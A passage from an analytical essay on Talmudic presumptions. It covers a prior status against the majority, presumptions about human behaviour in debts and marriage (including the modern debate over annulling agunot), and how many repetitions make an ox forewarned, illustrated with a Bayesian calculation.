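The Tosafot answer that water usually drains little by little, so a pool may well have been short earlier, while a mark usually shrinks below the minimum size all at once. They therefore suppose that the mark shrank only recently and was still large enough when the priest went out. It makes no difference if the mark shrank later in the week but before the visitor entered, because under Torah law a quarantined house stays impure until the priest inspects it again.

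On this account, one has to know how a thing usually changes as well as count the factors. The Talmudic rabbis had rejected gradual change only as a way of distinguishing the pool from the woman, so the Tosafot can still use it to distinguish the pool from the mark. But their answer depends on the claim that marks shrink suddenly, and they offer no evidence for it.

Some changes happen on a schedule. In Talmudic law, a father could betroth his daughter until she reached full maturity, which the rabbis expected six months after the first stage of adulthood. In one case, on the last day of the six months, a father who is travelling betroths his daughter to one man while she betroths herself to another in the city, and that day she is found to be mature. Rav, a third-century Babylonian rabbi, ruled that since she is mature now, she was already mature in the morning, so only her own betrothal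 counts. His colleague Shmuel thought that the signs of maturity might have appeared only later in the day, so both betrothals must be treated as possibly valid.

The rabbis challenge Shmuel with the ruling on the pool, and he can give the same answer. Two factors count against the man who immersed, but only one, the girl's present maturity, counts against the father's betrothal. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *79a* presents this as a general disagreement about whether an earlier status lasts until people discover the change.

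The law follows Rav, but the Tosafot limit his ruling to the physical signs of maturity, which they say usually appear by the morning. On their reading, the ruling does not mean that one should always project the present state backwards. An earlier status is also a poor guide when everyone expects it to end that day. The Talmud has Rav argue that one cannot presume the girl's body stayed as it was, because it was due to mature.

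### Evidence about the date

A known cause can help date a change. If a slaughterer's knife has a nick, the slaughter is invalid. In a case from Chullin, printed by Hadran, a man slaughters an animal, breaks bones with the knife, and then finds a nick. Rav Huna forbids the meat because the hide of the neck may have nicked the knife before it made the cut. Rav Chisda permits it. He reasons that bone certainly nicks a knife while hide only might, and that a doubtful cause does not override a certain one. The law follows Rav Chisda if the man broke bones with the knife after the slaughter, and Rav Huna if he did not.

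This seems to conflict with the ruling on the pool, since two factors count against the meat. The knife is nicked now, and the animal was forbidden while alive. The Talmud's defence of Rav Chisda is that the knife became flawed but the animal did not. The Tosafot point out that the pool likewise became flawed while the man did not, and yet the man is impure.

They propose two answers. One is that breaking bones certainly damages a knife, so the nick has a known cause that came after the slaughter. The other is that the slaughter was invalid only if the nick came from the hide, came before the man had cut far enough, and was in the part of the blade that did the cutting. Nothing like this is known about the pool. If someone had seen water pouring out of a crack on day 20, the case would be much closer to that of the knife.

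Sometimes the damage shows how old it is. In Hadran's *Ketubot 76*, a butcher opens an animal and finds a needle in the wall of its second stomach. If the needle pierced all the way through the wall before the slaughter, the animal is a treifa. A drop of congealed blood on the needle shows that it did. If a scab has formed over the wound, the wound was there three days before the slaughter.

The scab matters because the butcher may have bought the animal recently. Dafyomi.co.il's *A Safek About When an Animal Became Tereifah* explains that if the animal was already a treifa when he bought it, the sale was a mistake, and he returns the carcass and gets his money back. Suppose he slaughters it on day 30 and finds a scab, which means the wound dates from day 27 or earlier. If he bought the animal on day 28, the seller must refund him. If he bought it on day 20, the scab does not settle the dispute,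 because the needle could have gone through at any time up to day 27.

When there is no scab, the rabbis require proof from whoever is claiming the money, rather than counting factors as they did with the pool. The claimant is usually the butcher, since sellers do not normally hand over an animal until they have been paid. Nobody may eat the meat if the needle went through at any time before the slaughter, so the date of the wound decides only who bears the loss.

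## What may be presumed about how people behave?

Most creditors, like the butcher who finds a needle in an animal, have to prove their claims. Sefaria's *Bava Batra 6a* quotes a Mishnah in which a man admits in front of witnesses that he owes someone a hundred dinars. The next day the creditor asks for the money, and the man says he has already paid it. He owes nothing more. His admission established the debt a day earlier, but that is not enough to take money from the person who holds it.

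A court can decide a case on a presumption about how people behave. Suppose a lender and a borrower agree on repayment in thirty days. As soon as day 30 begins, the lender asks for his money, and the borrower says that he paid on day 20. The court makes him pay, because it presumes that people do not pay their debts early. The judges rely on a claim about borrowers in general, without any special knowledge of this one. Such a claim can be wrong, and whether it is true can change over the centuries.

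The Jewish Encyclopedia lists several of these behavioural presumptions, including that an employer pays a day labourer at the end of the day, that an agent does the job he was sent to do, and that nobody lets himself be robbed without a struggle. The Talmudic rabbis used the last of these to explain why Exodus allows a householder to kill a burglar who tunnels into his house. The burglar knows that the owner will resist, so he has presumably come prepared to kill him.

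### The borrower who says he paid early

The rule about early payment comes from Resh Lakish, a third-century rabbi in the Land of Israel. In Hadran's *Bava Batra 5*, he remarks that a lender would be happy just to be paid on time. Abaye and Rava disagree, saying that a borrower sometimes comes into money and pays at once so that the lender will stop bothering him.

The rabbis look for evidence that people pay early in a Mishnah about two neighbours whose courtyard wall has collapsed. Each must help to rebuild it to a height of four cubits, about two metres. If one of them later says that the other never paid his half, he has to prove it. This rule would be too obvious to state if the other man claimed to have paid when the wall was finished, so he must be claiming to have paid before then. That would show that people do pay early, as Abaye and Rava thought. The rabbis answer that a share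 of the cost falls due with each row of the wall, so a man who paid before the wall was finished could still have been paying on time.

A neighbour owes nothing for the part of a wall above four cubits unless he uses the extra height, for instance by building a second wall nearby so that he can lay a roof across the two. He then owes half the cost, and if he says he has paid, he must prove it. This rule seems to support Resh Lakish, but the rabbis reject this proof too, because the neighbour had a special reason to delay payment: he doubted that a court would make him contribute at all.

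Since neither text settled the matter, judges went on ruling both ways. Rav Pappa and Rav Huna son of Rav Yehoshua followed Abaye and Rava, while Mar bar Rav Ashi followed Resh Lakish. The Talmud decides for Resh Lakish, even when the borrower has died and the lender is claiming from his orphans. A lender must normally swear that the father had not already paid him before he can collect from orphans, but in this case he can collect without the oath.

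Nobody in this debate proposes counting how many borrowers pay early. According to a discussion on Avraham's website, this suggests that the rabbis were arguing about human nature and not about numbers. The same discussion points out that courts do not take money from its holder on the basis of a majority, so a count would not have helped Resh Lakish anyway. But Abaye and Rava did appeal to facts. They described a common situation in which a borrower has the means and a motive to pay early, and Resh Lakish's view is plausible only if that situation is rare.

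Later law gives a firmer basis for the presumption that borrowers don't repay early. The Jewish Press (2018), in a column on the *Shulchan Arukh*, explains that the presumption applies only if the loan had an agreed date. The borrower presumably asked for that date because he needed the time to raise the money, so when he says he paid early, he contradicts what he first told the lender. Another column in The Jewish Press explains that a dead borrower's heirs can still avoid paying if they bring witnesses who saw him repay or a receipt that witnesses signed.

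### Would a liar have told a better lie?

Now suppose that the lender waits until day 40, and the borrower again says that he paid on day 20. This time he could have said that he paid on day 30, and the court would have believed him. Jewish law often accepts the argument, known as *miggo*, that if he were lying, he would have told the lie that was sure to work.

The rabbis ask whether this argument still helps a borrower when there is a presumption against him. Both sides rely on a claim about how people behave, either that borrowers do not pay early or that liars choose the best lie they have. The rabbis again try to answer the question from the two rulings about the wall, but reject both as proof for the same reasons as before.

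Rav Acha son of Rava then turns to the same Mishnah's case of the man who admitted owing a hundred dinars. If the man says the next day, "Nothing of yours is in my possession", he has to pay. Rav Acha suggests that he means he paid before the debt was due. The court does not believe him even though he could have said that he paid on time, which would show that *miggo* does not work against a presumption. The rabbis reply that he may mean there never was a loan. He would then lose because his own admission proves that he borrowed the money, and someone who says he never borrowed is in effect saying that he never repaid.

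The discussion ends without an answer. *Miggo* is weaker if the borrower does not know the law, because he may not realise that it is safer to say day 30. But the presumption has exceptions too, as Abaye and Rava showed. If the question stays open, the usual rule for disputed money would favour the borrower, who is holding it.

### What people would not say to someone's face

Another presumption is that nobody is brazen enough to deny a debt in front of his creditor. In the tractate Bava Metzia, the Babylonian rabbi Rabbah uses it to explain why, under biblical law, a man who admits to part of a debt must swear that he does not owe the rest. *Miggo* would spare him the oath if he could have told the better lie of denying the whole debt, but Rabbah says he could not have brought himself to do so, facing the person who had lent him the money. He may be denying part of it only to gain time until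 he can pay.

Rav Hamnuna, a Babylonian rabbi, applied the same idea to marriage. If a woman tells her husband "You divorced me", the court believes her. The reason, in the translation given in *To the moon Alice* (Greene, 2022), is that she would not dare to lie to his face when he knows the truth. She was last known to be married, so the presumption of continuing status would leave her married, but Rav Hamnuna's presumption overrides it even though she has no document to show. Evidence can override his presumption in turn. The Talmud discusses a wife who names the witnesses to her divorce, and they say that it never happened.

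This ruling depends on how boldly wives speak to their husbands. Moses Isserles, the sixteenth-century Polish rabbi whose glosses adapted the *Shulchan Arukh* for Ashkenazi Jews, cites an opinion that a court should no longer believe such a woman, because impudence has become common (Even ha-Ezer 17:2). On this view, Rav Hamnuna's presumption described manners that had since changed, so he could still have been right about the women of his own time.

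### "Better to live as two"

Resh Lakish is also the source of the most disputed behavioural presumption today, that a woman prefers almost any husband to none. He said, "It is better to live as two than to dwell in widowhood." In the tractate Yevamot, three other rabbis add similar sayings. One says that a woman whose husband is no bigger than an ant still places her seat among the great. The passage ends with another explanation, that such wives have affairs and pass the children off as their husbands'.

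The saying matters because a Jewish marriage normally ends only when the husband dies or gives his wife a *get*, a bill of divorce. If he disappears, loses his mind or refuses to give one, she is an *agunah*, a chained wife, and may not remarry. If she has a child with another man, that child is a *mamzer*, whom most Jews may not marry. A court can free her without a *get* if it finds that she married by mistake, much as a buyer can cancel the purchase of defective goods. Bleich's *Survey of Recent Halakhic Periodical Literature* notes that Jewish law has long recognised this kind of annulment but that it was seldom available to an *agunah*.

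Resh Lakish's saying is one obstacle to a woman's claim that she married by mistake. The tractate Bava Kamma considers a childless widow whose late husband's brother has a repulsive skin disease. Biblical law binds her to him until he marries her or releases her in a ceremony. The rabbis ask why she is not free without the ceremony, since she would never have married her husband had she known she would be bound to this brother. They answer that everyone can testify that she would have, because, as Resh Lakish said, it is better to live as two. If a woman would knowingly accept any husband at all, she can never make that claim.

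*Tav Lemeitav Tan Du Mi-Lemeitav Armalu* (Halperin-Kaddari, 2004) shows from the rulings of later authorities that they read the saying more narrowly. Yair Bacharach, in seventeenth-century Germany, thought that it was about sexual desire and therefore could not apply to a woman whose husband was impotent. He offered this as theory and declined to act on it, but Isaac Elhanan Spector in nineteenth-century Lithuania and Moshe Feinstein in twentieth-century New York did act on it.

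Feinstein also reexamined the widow's case. Her husband was healthy, and only his brother was ill. The case therefore shows at most that a woman will accept a good husband despite a remote risk of being bound to a bad brother-in-law, not that she will accept a bad husband. On this basis he released women whose husbands had been impotent or mentally ill before the wedding and had not told them.

### Can a presumption about people expire?

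Emanuel Rackman, an American Orthodox rabbi who had trained as a lawyer, wanted to go further. In *One Man's Judaism* (1970), he argues that the saying is a presumption about "a state of mind", and that this state of mind has changed. Women once preferred a bad marriage to none because life as a spinster was so wretched. That life is now less wretched, and an *agunah* is far worse off than a spinster. He writes that most Jewish women would never agree to a marriage that could leave them chained to a man who is insane or who refuses to divorce them.

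He was probably the target of a 1975 address to rabbis by Joseph B. Soloveitchik, the leading Talmudist of American Modern Orthodoxy. In *Remarks Made to RIETS Rabbinic Alumni*, Soloveitchik says that the Talmudic rabbis' presumptions rest on "permanent ontological principles" and not on passing patterns of behaviour. He derives this one from Genesis 3:16, where God tells Eve that her desire will be for her husband. In his view, a woman suffers from solitude far more than a man does, and no change in her social position or in the law can alter that.

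His strongest argument, which does not depend on this view of women, is that a great many laws rest on presumptions, and little of the law would be left if rabbis could revise each one to suit the outlook of their time. He compares halakha to geometry, where a psychological explanation of why Euclid believed that parallel lines never meet would not affect the postulate. Mathematicians have since built geometries without that postulate, but Soloveitchik could have accepted this because those are different systems from Euclid's.

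The argument about solitude is weaker. Even if unmarried women are lonelier than unmarried men, the legal question is how a woman's life alone compares with her life with a particular kind of husband. She could suffer badly from solitude and still prefer it to living with a cruel husband.

The history also fits poorly with his view. Halperin-Kaddari finds that none of the primary sources that use Resh Lakish's saying calls it a chazaka. Rashi described it as something women say, and an earlier commentary, from the time of the *geonim* (the heads of the Babylonian academies after the Talmud), described it as a popular proverb. She also mentions that later authorities stopped applying the presumption that no man wants his sexual relations to be promiscuous, which had implied that a man who slept with a woman might have meant to marry her. Together with the opinion that Isserles cites, this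 suggests that behavioural presumptions have lapsed before without destroying the law.

Soloveitchik's side can reply that a mistake would do more harm under Rackman's change. When a court stops believing a wife who says she is divorced, the worst result of a mistake is that a divorced woman is still treated as married and cannot remarry. If Rackman was wrong about what women prefer, his change would let married women remarry, and the children of those second marriages would be *mamzerim*.

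Feinstein avoided the choice between them. When someone suggested to him that modern women are fussier about husbands than women used to be, he disagreed, citing Talmudic passages to show that most women had always cared whom they married. If he was right, the presumption has not expired, because it never covered most bad husbands. In some cases he also relied on what the wife did, such as leaving as soon as she learned the truth.

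Avraham separates the legal rule from the facts it depends on. According to a correspondent's summary of his view in *Learning from Presumptions*, the Talmud's early-payment case teaches that a strong enough presumption can justify taking money from the person holding it, but whether people pay early depends on the context. Where early payment is common, a court should not presume against it. Avraham gives modern mortgages as a possible example. They carry interest, so a borrower can save money by paying early, whereas biblical law forbids interest on loans between Jews. The correspondent objects that a mortgage also has a due date, and that by setting one, the parties show they do not expect earlier payment.

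Avraham suggests that women in earlier times may have accepted harsher risks in marriage for the sake of a home, and that if they no longer do, rabbis should re-examine the presumption, preferably with surveys. Rackman had also proposed a survey of women's preferences, but Soloveitchik would have denied that the results had any bearing on the law.

Even if the presumption has lapsed, an *agunah* who wants an annulment must show that something was already wrong at the wedding, just as a buyer cannot return a cow because lightning later struck it. Rackman argued that a husband who becomes vicious usually had a neurosis all along, which nobody could have foreseen. JOFA's *Freeing Agunot*, a defence of the rabbinical court that Rackman helped to found in the 1990s, similarly holds that a court may presume that some psychological defects existed before the marriage. This reasoning projects a present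 condition into the past, as the Sages did with the pool. But a difficult marriage can also make people behave badly when they had not done so before.

Rackman recognised the danger that almost any marriage could then be annulled. He answered that decent couples would still divorce with a *get*, so the change would affect only cases where one spouse was cruel or vengeful. Lamm (2009), a former president of Yeshiva University, replies in his sympathetic but critical memoir *Rabbi Emanuel Rackman Z'L* that couples who know an annulment is available may stop trying to repair their marriages. He adds that almost no Orthodox rabbi would accept the annulments, so the women whom Rackman's court released could find hardly anyone to marry them again.

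## How many times must something happen before it is presumed to happen again?

Unlike a behavioural presumption, a presumption by repetition comes from one individual's own record, as with the goring ox.

Exodus 21:28–36 distinguishes an ox that gores unexpectedly from one known to gore habitually. If an ordinary ox injures a neighbour's animal, its owner pays half the damage, and the neighbour can collect only from the value of the ox that gored. If people knew that the ox had gored "from yesterday and the day before yesterday" and the owner still did not secure it, he pays in full, out of his best property. The rabbis call a habitual gorer *mu'ad*, or forewarned.

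The Mishnah, in Hadran's *Bava Kamma 23*, gives two ways to tell a forewarned ox from an ordinary one. Rabbi Yehuda holds that an ox becomes forewarned when witnesses testify that it gored on three different days, and becomes ordinary again after three days without goring. Rabbi Meir holds that three gorings are enough, even on one day, and that the ox becomes ordinary again when children can pet it without being gored.

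Abaye derived Rabbi Yehuda's three days from the wording of Exodus, so an ox's owner first pays in full for the fourth goring. Rava counted only two earlier days in the same words, so the owner pays in full for the third. The discussion in Sefaria's *Bava Batra 28a* assumes that full payment begins with the fourth.

In Hadran's *Bava Kamma 24*, Rabbi Meir argues that if gorings spread out over time make an owner liable, gorings close together should do so all the more. His opponents cite the case of a woman who bleeds outside her normal period. Bleeding on three consecutive days gives her a severe impurity, but bleeding three times in one day does not. Rabbi Meir answers that the Torah specifically mentions days in her case.

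Whether he is right about oxen depends partly on why they gore. According to Taragin's *Is the Mu'ad Process Purely Empirical?*, some medieval commentators thought Rabbi Yehuda would blame several gorings in one day on illness or a bad day. Taragin also suggests that Rabbi Yehuda may have seen the three days as a formal procedure for changing the ox's legal status, which nobody may shorten however dangerous the ox looks.

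The law follows Rabbi Yehuda on how an ox becomes forewarned and Rabbi Meir on how it loses that status. Rav Nachman, a Babylonian rabbi, defended this combination by citing Rabbi Yosei, who had held it. Rava replied that Rabbi Shimon had held the reverse combination, so the same argument could support the opposite ruling. Rav Nachman answered only that he trusted Rabbi Yosei's reasoning.

### Does the warning concern the ox or its owner?

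Suppose three pairs of witnesses come to court on the same day and testify that an ox gored on three different days. If the testimony is meant to establish the ox's nature, the ox is now forewarned. If it is meant to put the owner on notice, he can object that he has only just heard about the gorings.

The rabbis look for an answer in a baraita about false witnesses. It rules that if all three pairs of witnesses turn out to have lied, they share the penalty for trying to make the owner pay in full. This ruling seems to rest on the assumption that they came together to have the ox declared forewarned. Rav Kahana objected that the last pair could say they wanted only half damages for the goring they described. Ravina, a later Babylonian rabbi, replied that these witnesses may have recognised the owner but not the ox. In that case they could not have been seeking half damages, which are paid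 from the value of a particular ox. They would be telling the owner that he has a gorer somewhere in his herd and must guard all of it.

Maimonides leaves the question undecided in his chapter on the subject, translated in *Establishing Mu'ad Status*, so in such a case the owner pays half. He also rules that a forewarned ox becomes ordinary again if its owner sells or gives it away, but not if he lends it. Selling an ox does not calm it, so this rule is easier to explain if the warning is for the owner. But the test with the children concerns only the ox's temperament, so the status probably depends on both the owner's warning and the ox's temperament.

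The earlier gorings must also resemble the new one. An ox forewarned for goring other oxen is not forewarned for goring people. If an ox gores only on Sabbaths, its owner pays full damages for a goring on the Sabbath and half damages for one during the week. Rashi suggested that an ox might behave this way because it is resting from work and feels its yoke less, while the Jerusalem Talmud suggests that it does not recognise people in their Sabbath clothes. An ox can also be forewarned for goring when it hears a ram's horn.

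Sometimes the record fits more than one pattern. Maimonides describes an ox that gores three species on alternate days and ignores three other species on the days between. He considers it forewarned only for the three species it gored, and only on those alternate days. Avraham defends this ruling in *Two Comments on the Presumption of a Mu'ad Ox*. The ox may dislike certain species or be aggressive every other day, and since nobody knows which, the court should assume only what the record has proved.

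### Two deaths or three?

The rabbis disagreed about the number in a much graver case, recorded in the tractate Yevamot (Sefaria). A woman's first two sons have died after circumcision. Rabbi Judah the Prince rules that she should not circumcise the third, while his father, Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel, rules that she should, but that she should not circumcise a fourth if the third also dies.

Another baraita reverses the names, so the rabbis turn to actual cases. Three sisters in Tzippori, a town in Galilee, had each lost a son after circumcision, and Rabban Shimon ben Gamliel told the fourth sister not to circumcise her son. This shows that deaths among sisters' sons count together, but it doesn't prove that he required three deaths, since he might have told the third sister the same after only two. In another family, two sisters' sons had died, and Rabbi Yochanan told the third sister to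 circumcise hers.

Abaye warned the man who reported Rabbi Yochanan's ruling to be sure of it, because he was permitting something that might be both forbidden and dangerous. Abaye then relied on the report himself and married Chuma, whose first two husbands had died. He died as well. Rava was astonished that Abaye had taken the risk, since Abaye himself had called this reporter unreliable. Rava also asked whether a ruling about circumcision applied to marriage at all. It did, because in a baraita the same two rabbis disagree over whether a twice-widowed woman may marry again.

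The rabbis then ask what could cause such deaths. For circumcision, they answer that in some families the blood does not clot well, which fits haemophilia, a condition sons inherit through their mothers. For marriage, Rav Huna blamed something in the woman's body that harms the men who sleep with her, and Rav Ashi blamed her constellation, or bad luck. They would disagree about a husband who died falling out of a palm tree, because bad luck could explain his death but her body could not. Avraham, in *Learning from Experience*, infers that repetition alone is not enough, and that people generalise from it when they have a theory that would explain the events. But he allows that attributing deaths to "luck" may just mean having no theory.

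Someone asked Rav Yosef, a Babylonian rabbi, about each of the two views, and he said that both were law. Rava explained that two events are enough for marriage and for lashes, while menstrual dates and goring oxen require three. The rule on lashes concerns a man whom the court has flogged twice for the same sin. If he commits it again, the court shuts him in a narrow cell and feeds him barley until his stomach bursts.

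Rava's list does not include circumcision. Dafyomi.co.il's *A Chazakah for Children to Die from Bris Milah* reports that two leading medieval codifiers grouped it with marriage because a life is at risk, and the *Shulchan Arukh* also presumes danger after two deaths. The third son must still be circumcised eventually, but Maimonides tells the parents to wait until he is older and stronger, since they can circumcise him later but cannot bring him back to life.

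The *Shulchan Arukh* also counts the sons of one father by different wives. Isserles cites the opinion that only the mother matters, which is correct if the cause was haemophilia. But he too would postpone the circumcision because of the danger.

### Why would an ox need more than a widow?

Many medieval commentators thought the Talmud never decided between two and three events, and that Rava was applying the ordinary rules for doubt. Where life is at risk, one acts after two. A court does not take money when there is doubt, so the owner of an ox pays only half the damages until it has gored three times. A woman's expected menstrual dates, when she and her husband must abstain from sex, are a rabbinic matter, so the doubt is resolved leniently and three events are needed to establish a date.

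*Keren Orah*, a nineteenth-century commentary, objects that if the court requires three gorings only because it may not take money when in doubt, two quiet days should be enough to make the ox ordinary again, since that change lets its owner keep his money. But Rabbi Yehuda requires three.

Avraham answers that Rava was not applying the rules for doubt. Removing an existing status takes strong evidence, whoever gains by it, but a slight advantage is enough when there is no status to remove. His example is a river boat that two men claim and neither holds. The Talmud lets the stronger man take it. The Rosh, a medieval codifier, explained that the true owner will probably fight harder. This is weak evidence, and no court would use it to take a boat from someone who already held it. But when nobody holds the boat, ignoring this evidence would favour the claimant with even less evidence on his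 side.

This explains why an ox must gore three times better than it explains why two deaths are enough for a widow, since she was free to marry and so also had a status to lose. The danger to her next husband explains her case more easily. Neither explanation fits the man in the cell, who had a good name to lose and whose own life was at stake. The Jewish Encyclopedia adds the Rosh's suggestion that Rabbi Judah himself required three events in monetary cases. The Mishnah he edited does require three gorings and mentions no one who would accept two.

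Avraham doubts that three events are equally strong evidence in every case. He compares the number to the three years of a bachelor's degree. Physics and literature take different amounts of time to learn, but universities require three years for both so that there is one standard, and the law requires three events for the same reason.

### What three gorings would prove

Some invented numbers illustrate his point. Suppose that 1 ox in 100 is dangerous, that a dangerous ox gores half the times it meets another animal, and that an ordinary ox gores 1 time in 20. Then out of 80,000 oxen, 800 are dangerous and 79,200 are ordinary.

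On the first occasion, 400 dangerous oxen and 3,960 ordinary ones gore, so an ox that has gored once has about a 9% chance of being dangerous. Of these, 200 dangerous oxen and 198 ordinary ones gore again on the second occasion, so an ox that has gored twice has a 50% chance. On the third, 100 dangerous oxen and about 10 ordinary ones gore again, and the chance rises to 91%.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule. Each goring multiplies the odds that the ox is dangerous by ten, because a dangerous ox is ten times as likely to gore. The result therefore depends heavily on how common dangerous oxen were to begin with:

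| Dangerous oxen in the herd | After one goring | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Two gorings in the fiercest herd are about as convincing as three in the middle herd. As Avraham says, a court that always waits for three gorings accepts different levels of certainty for different herds.

How unusual the event is also matters. Eisenberg (2022), writing on medical ethics, describes the events that establish a presumption as unusual. Healthy babies rarely die after circumcision, so each death in a family greatly raises the odds of a hereditary cause. But husbands often died young in the ancient world, so the deaths of two husbands are weak evidence that their wife was the cause.

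The law may sometimes act on less evidence because of how much harm a mistake would do. If the chance is 50%, a court that awarded full damages would wrong the owner half the time, but a parent facing the same chance of danger to a son has good reason to wait. By that reasoning even a 9% chance might justify waiting, yet neither Rabbi Judah nor his father stops after one death.

The calculation treats each goring as separate evidence. If an ox gores three times in one afternoon because it is ill, the second and third gorings add almost nothing, and the chance stays near 9%. Rabbi Yehuda's requirement that the gorings occur on separate days guards against this.

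The calculation also assumes that goring reveals a nature the ox already had, but it might instead create a habit. Meir of Rothenburg, a thirteenth-century German rabbi, applied Rabbi Meir's argument to habits of speech. Every autumn, Jews start adding a phrase about wind and rain to their daily prayers. For the first thirty days, someone who cannot remember whether he said it must assume that he forgot. Meir of Rothenburg said the phrase ninety times on the first day, to match thirty days of three prayers each, and considered himself used to it. His French contemporary Rabbenu Peretz objected that gorings close together may reveal an ox's nature, but repeating a phrase in quick succession does not form a habit of speech. The *Shulchan Arukh* follows Meir of Rothenburg, although his proof rests on a view of oxen that the law rejects.

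### How a pattern ends

Rabbi Yehuda's rule requires three days in each direction, but on the same invented numbers, a quiet meeting with another animal is weaker evidence than a goring. A dangerous ox stays calm half the time, so three quiet meetings after three gorings lower the chance that it is dangerous only from 91% to about 60%. Rabbi Meir's test may be better, because an ox that stays calm while children pull at it has been tested harder than one that nobody bothered. Maimonides adopts this test but doesn't say how often the children must play with the ox.

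The tractate Niddah gives more detailed rules for menstrual dates. Rav Pappa explains that a woman must be cautious about a date after bleeding on it once, but the date becomes fixed only after three times. A fixed date lapses after she has bled on a different day three times, while a date based on one or two occasions lapses after a single exception.

Even when three occurrences are required, it can be unclear what to count. Suppose a woman bleeds on the fifteenth of one month, the sixteenth of the next and the seventeenth of the third. Rav counts three events and considers the pattern fixed, while Shmuel counts the one-day shifts between them, of which there are only two, and waits for a third. Maimonides uses Shmuel's method for an ox that gores on those dates, so the ox becomes forewarned only after it gores again in the fourth month.

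Akiva Eiger, a leading authority of the early nineteenth century, cites an opinion that if two sons died after circumcision but the third survived, this one survival may end the presumption. The opinion distinguishes such a family from the cases of oxen and menstrual dates, which depend on fixing a time. But if the cause is haemophilia, one son's survival does little to show that later sons would be safe, because each son of a carrier has an even chance of not inheriting it.

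A new status also need not apply to the past. A woman who has had no children in two marriages of ten years each may next marry only a man who already has children. In Sefaria's text, the rabbis ask whether her first two husbands can reclaim what they paid her on divorce if her third marriage is childless too, since that suggests she was infertile all along. The husbands cannot, because she can answer that she has only now become weak.

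If she then has children with a fourth husband, the third might say that he would never have divorced her had he known she could conceive. That would make the divorce void and her new children *mamzerim*. Rav Pappa objects that the rabbis could not ignore this problem even if everyone kept quiet. The rabbis therefore conclude that she has only now recovered. Both answers date the change as late as possible, unlike the Sages' ruling on the pool.

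## What happens when the majority points against the prior status?

An earlier status can conflict with what usually happens. The standard case, in *Mishnayos Taharos Perek 3 Mishnah 8*, is a young child found beside a batch of pure dough with a piece of dough in his hand. Rabbi Meir rules that the batch is still pure. The Sages rule that it is impure, because children handle things.

Nobody saw what the child did, and commentators disagree about what is in doubt. Rashi thought the piece of dough in the child's hand proves that he touched the batch, so the question is whether he was impure. Most children poke about in rubbish heaps, where they are liable to touch the carcass of one of the small creeping animals that Leviticus lists as sources of impurity. Rashi's grandson Rabbenu Tam thought the child was certainly impure, since menstruating women hug and kiss children. For him, the question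 is whether the child took the piece himself or a pure person gave it to him. The Tosafot, in the Steinsaltz Center's *Niddah Daf 18a*, support Rabbenu Tam with an early ruling by Rabbi Yose that the dough is impure only if the child could reach it. The child's reach would not matter if everyone knew that he had touched the batch.

On either reading, most children in this position would have made the dough impure, but the dough was last known to be pure. In the Talmud's explanation, the Sages disregard the minority of children who do not handle things, so the majority prevails over the dough's earlier status. Rabbi Meir counts that minority together with the dough's earlier purity, and the two weaken the majority. Rashi describes this as two considerations against one.

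The Sages need not object to counting considerations. The *Babylonian Talmud* counts them in the case of the bride with blemishes, where the presumption that no man is content with such a wife fails because two presumptions oppose it. If the blemishes came to light before the betrothal, the presumption that her body was sound no longer applies. The two remaining presumptions cancel each other, and the money stays with the husband. The disagreement about the dough is over whether a minority counts as a consideration at all.

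### What does the minority add?

Greene (2022) quotes the same argument in a passage about a childless widow who does not know whether her late husband's other wife has had a child. If the other wife has, the widow may marry anyone; otherwise, she is bound to her husband's brother. The other wife probably did have a child, but a minority of women miscarry. Adding that minority to the presumption that the widow is bound makes the two sides equal, so she may marry neither the brother nor anyone else.

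When the considerations are evenly balanced, the widow cannot marry but the dough remains pure. The Tosafot explain this difference by the rules for doubtful impurity. Doubts about impurity in private places are resolved strictly, a rule that comes from the law of the suspected wife, who can be asked what happened. A young child cannot give an account of what happened, so a doubt that depends on him is resolved leniently, and Rabbi Meir needs only an even balance to rule the dough pure.

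But if Rabbi Meir takes the minority seriously, that alone should create a doubt, and he would not need the dough's earlier purity. The Tosafot answer that he mentions the earlier purity to show that it does not support the majority. If it did, the children who do not handle things would be "a minority of a minority", which even Rabbi Meir ignores. Rabinovitch (1969) describes another limit on his view, which is that he relies on a majority nobody has counted if it is overwhelming, as with the presumption that court scribes know the law.

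The even balance cannot be literal arithmetic. If 80 children in 100 would have made the dough impure, the dough's earlier purity would have to count as 60 children, so that together with the other 20 it equals the 80. If only 60 in 100 would have made it impure, the earlier purity would have to count as 20. No fixed weight produces a tie in both cases. Besides, an estimate of 80 percent already allows for the other 20 percent, so adding them again counts them twice. The Sages' position is sounder as a view about likelihood, but Rabbi Meir's makes more sense as a view about what justifies changing a status, namely that a generalisation with many exceptions is not a good enough reason.

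### Burning the priests' dough

If the dough is teruma, the priests must also decide whether to burn it. Resh Lakish, citing Rabbi Oshaya, said they burn it based on the presumption about children. Rabbi Yochanan said they only suspend it.

A baraita in the Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Peh, Part 4* supports Rabbi Yochanan with a similar case. Chickens are in a house with dough and impure liquid, and someone finds peck marks in the dough. The priests neither eat the dough nor burn it. Rabbi Yochanan applied this ruling only to clear liquid, since murky liquid on the chickens' beaks would have left a visible trace.

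In another case, however, Rabbi Yochanan agrees that priests burn the dough. Pieces of flesh turn up in dough in a house that has both creeping animals and frogs. Frogs do not cause impurity, but one kind of creeping animal looks much like a frog, so nobody can tell which kind of animal the pieces came from. If most of the animals are creeping animals, the dough is impure and the priests burn it, but if most are frogs, it is pure. Maimonides, in Sefaria's translation, follows Rabbi Yochanan in all three cases.

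This dough was also pure before the flesh fell in, so Rabbi Yochanan cannot have thought that an earlier status always prevents burning. According to Yeshivat Har Etzion's *How Strong Are Halakhic Assumptions?*, Rashi explains that the animals are a "majority before us" (*rubba de-ita kamman*), which people in the house can see and count. The claim about children rests on a "majority not before us" (*rubba de-leita kamman*), which is projected from experience. The Fuchsberg Center's *Kiddushin, Daf Peh, Part 3* takes Rashi to mean that a projected majority is weaker.

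That is hard to reconcile with Rabbi Yochanan's list, in Hadran's *Niddah 18*, of three cases in which the Sages treated a majority as certain. In one, a woman who miscarries a hand with recognisable fingers counts as having given birth, because most fetuses are fully formed and the hand presumably came from one of them. This is also a projected majority, since nobody can count all pregnancies. The Tosafot point out that the women in these cases were also presumed pure beforehand, yet priests burn teruma on the basis of the majority.

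Rabbenu Tam therefore explains instead that "most children" is not a full majority. Under Torah law the case is evenly balanced and the dough is pure. The rabbis declared the dough impure because people take "most children" for a majority, and such a precaution is a reason not to eat teruma, but not to destroy it. This explanation fits all of Rabbi Yochanan's rulings, but it means that the standard example of a majority overriding an earlier status does not really show that, at least in Torah law.

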